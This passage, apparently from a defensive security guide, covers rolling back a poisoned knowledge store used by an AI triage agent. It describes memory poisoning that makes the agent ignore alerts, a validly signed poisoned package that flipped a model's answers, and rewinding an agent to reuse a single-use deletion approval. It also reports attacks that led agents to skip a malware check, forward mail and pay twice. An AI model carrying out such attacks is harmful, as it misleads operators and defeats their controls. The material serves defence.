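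A tombstone on a snapshot does not cover the versions inside it, so another snapshot could bring back the same false note. In the paper's main text, the monitor checks both the snapshot and each version in it for tombstones before restoring, but the step-by-step protocol checks only the snapshot. A team building a similar system should check both.

### What the extra checks cost

Burke and colleagues measured REBOUND on software deployment, where a restore returns a service to an earlier release. They ran GitLab pipelines for three programs on cloud machines with encrypted memory. REBOUND added less than a second to building and deploying two of the programs, and about ten seconds to the third, the SQLite database, which took 220 seconds without it. A restore took about 20 seconds, including less than one second for REBOUND.

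Burke and colleagues tested releases of 5 to 25 objects, not a knowledge store, which would contain many more. After 100 releases of 25 objects, a change or restore took 0.5 to 1 second per object. That is no burden for a team that edits 20 notes a day. But they say that multiplying the time per object gives an estimate for larger sets, so restoring 5,000 notes one by one would take between 42 and 83 minutes. The team could shorten this by restoring only the notes that had changed, or by treating the whole snapshot as a single object.

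Importing 5,000 notes would also create more records than the 2,700 in the largest test. The times grew more slowly than the number of records, so a larger store would probably still work. Burke and colleagues attribute much of the delay to fixed settings in Google's Tessera library, which limit how often the system can create a seal.

### Deleting later versions or adding a restored one

ChronoMem deletes the later snapshots when it restores an earlier one, which Su and colleagues compare to Git's "reset" command. Git's "revert" command instead adds a new change that undoes an earlier one. A post on Google's developer forum, *Vertex AI Agent Engine introduced Memory Revisions!*, compares the rollback in Google's Memory Bank to "revert". LanceDB's rollback also works like "revert".

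Suppose version 1 of the scanner note has the right address and an intruder writes version 2 with the wrong one, 10.2.0.41. The team then restores version 1. The table shows what is left afterwards.

| | Delete later versions | Add a restored version |
|---|---|---|
| Address the agent reads | 10.2.0.14 | 10.2.0.14 |
| Versions in the history | 1 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| The intruder's text | Gone from the history | Still in version 2 |
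| Evidence of the restore | None in the history | Version 3 is marked "restored to version 1" |

The agent behaves the same either way, but deletion makes the investigation much harder. If an alert's record mentions version 2, investigators cannot look up what that version contained. ChronoMem also has an event log, and its published restore procedure does not mention deleting events, so some of the text may survive in the log.

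An intruder could also use deletion to remove the evidence. They could write the false note at 9:00, scan the network while the agent ignores the alerts, and restore version 1 at 10:00. Nothing in the version history would show that the note had ever changed.

If a team restores a transparency log by deleting its later entries, the restore would look like tampering even if it was authorised, and witnesses would refuse to cosign the log. If the team records the restore as a new entry instead, witnesses can cosign as usual.

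Keeping the false text is also risky, because the agent might still find it. The team has to remove version 2 from the search index and make sure the agent reads only the latest version of each note.

### Signed knowledge packages

Some agents run on isolated networks and cannot contact a log or a witness. They might instead receive their knowledge as signed packages, much as a device receives software updates. In their Raspberry Pi tests, published in October, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis compared two verifiers for such packages:

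- The basic verifier checked for a signature by any key the device had ever trusted, and checked the hashes of the files.
- The stricter verifier also required a higher version number than the installed package, an expiry date in the future, a key that nobody had revoked, and the right embedding model.

| Package | Basic verifier | Stricter verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Valid newer package | Accepts | Accepts |
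| Older package | Accepts | Rejects |
| Current package issued again | Accepts | Rejects |
| Expired package | Accepts | Rejects |
| Package for another embedding model | Accepts | Rejects |
| Package signed with a revoked key | Accepts | Rejects |
| Same, but labelled with the current key's name | Accepts | Rejects |
| Package signed with an unknown key | Rejects | Rejects |
| Package with an altered passage | Rejects | Rejects |
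| Package with an index from another build | Rejects | Rejects |
| Validly signed package with poisoned content | Accepts | Accepts |

The basic verifier accepted six of the nine attacks on the update process, and the stricter one rejected all nine. Both took about 4.5 milliseconds, so the extra checks added almost no time. The first version of the stricter verifier had a flaw. It checked the signature against any trusted key but looked up only the key named in the package, so an attacker with a revoked key could name the current key in the package and get it accepted. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found and fixed the flaw during their own review, then repeated the tests.

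The version number works like the counter and causes the same difficulty for an authorised restore. Even if package 14 turns out to be bad, the device will not go back to package 13, so the publisher has to release the contents of package 13 again as package 15, with a new signature.

A higher version number also does not show that a package is the newest. *RFC 9124* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, 2022), which covers updates for connected devices, describes a device that has been offline for a long time. If it has package 5 and the latest is 15, an attacker can send it package 9, which looks like an update. An expiry date helps only if the device's clock is right. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis did not test what happens if an attacker changes the clock or resets the stored version number.

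The poisoned package, which the researchers signed with the genuine key, contained 150 extra passages with wrong answers to 30 questions. The language model answered all 30 correctly before the device installed the package and none correctly afterwards. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave a different wrong answer to one. Further checks on whether the retrieved text supported each answer caught only one of the 14 planted answers. The questions came from a Wikipedia benchmark and the model was small, so we can't use these results to predict what would happen to a triage agent. But a false scanner note from an authorised publisher would also pass both verifiers.

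### What to leave out of the restore

A restore can undo security decisions along with the damage. Suppose the team revoked the analyst's stolen signing key on 20 April. If the 10 March snapshot includes the list of trusted keys, restoring that snapshot makes the stolen key valid again.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a similar problem with approvals. In its scenario, a manager gives an agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the agent has used it, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to just after it received the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only the approval's signature. When the server kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected the reused one. The test was small and used simulated services. To prevent such reuse, lists of revoked keys, used approvals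 and tombstones should be in a separate system that a restore does not touch.

A restore can also make the agent's own conclusions wrong. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that removes malware from a program, scans the result and records that it is clean. If somebody then restores the old files but leaves the agent's record in place, the agent may release the infected program as verified. Wu and colleagues used such mismatches to attack three agent frameworks. One attack bypassed a malware check, another forwarded mail without permission and the third made a payment twice.

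A triage agent might remember that it compared every exemption with the asset inventory on 12 April. If the team then restores the store to its 10 March state, that check no longer applies to the notes in the store. The team should delete the results of such checks and have the agent repeat them.

### A restore procedure

For the team in the running example, a restore could go as follows:

1. Disconnect the agent, stop all writes and copy the current store to write-once storage as evidence.
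2. Get a recent checkpoint with enough cosignatures and verify the list of restore points against it. Exclude anything with a tombstone.
3. Log a request that names the snapshot by its hash, lists the later entries to leave out, gives the reason and sets a time limit.
4. Ask two people other than the requester to approve it. Each of them compares the snapshot with the current store on their own computer, then signs the hash of the request.
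5. Load the snapshot on an isolated machine and check it against its manifest. Reapply the good later entries, and apply the current lists of revoked keys and withdrawn notes.
6. Add the restored notes to the log as new versions with pointers to their origins. Then log that the restore is complete, together with the two approvals.
7. Raise the counter if there is one, and collect new cosignatures.
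8. Send the agent test alerts from 10.2.0.14 and 10.2.0.41 before reconnecting it.

The approval has to be for one exact request. If the approvers signed only "restore the notes", an intruder could swap in another snapshot, or use the same approval again a month later.

The agent's software should enforce the procedure, which it can do by refusing a restored version unless the log contains the request, two valid approvals and the completion record. A monitor should also report every restore to the whole team immediately. A request without a completion record means a restore failed or somebody interrupted it, and either is worth investigating.

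### If the attacker holds the restore credentials

If a single password is enough to order a restore, an intruder who steals it can roll the store back without attacking the storage. They can request the copy from 19 April, and the reference monitor will seal it under a new counter value. The agent will accept it, and every proof will be valid. REBOUND guarantees only that the log shows which account gave the order. Burke and colleagues suggest requiring two of three administrators to approve destructive commands, or limiting how often anyone can issue them, but they built neither safeguard.

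The log record may come too late, since an agent can close an alert within a minute of a restore. The team could have the agent leave every alert open for the first hour after a restore, so that people have time to notice if they did not order the restore.

Permission to add tombstones is at least as dangerous. An intruder with it could mark every clean snapshot as ineligible and then delete the content. A retention lock would stop the deletion, and the team could later re-register the snapshots under new names. Tombstones should therefore need the same two approvals as a restore.

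An intruder can sometimes get around the two approvals without stealing either key. Moran and colleagues warn that someone who breaks into a signing server can make it sign things even if the key is locked in special hardware. Malware could also change a request before the approver signs it. The approvers should therefore use separate devices that display the details of what they are signing.

If an intruder obtains enough approvals or takes over the reference monitor, the store will accept any old state they choose. Moran and colleagues write that when an update authority is compromised, "the possibilities for defense are limited". The intruder still cannot rewrite the history that outside witnesses have cosigned or delete snapshots under a compliance-mode lock. To recover, the team would have to replace the stolen keys, using an emergency key kept offline, and then repeat the restore with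 new approvers.

A stolen signing key can also block future updates. If signers choose the version numbers, an intruder can publish a package with the highest number allowed, and the agent will reject every later genuine package as too old. The Update Framework, a project that protects software updates, calls this a fast-forward attack on its *Security* page. The agent can limit the damage by rejecting large jumps in the version number. If an attack succeeds anyway, somebody has to reset the number by hand, and the agent will then accept old packages until the team installs a current one.
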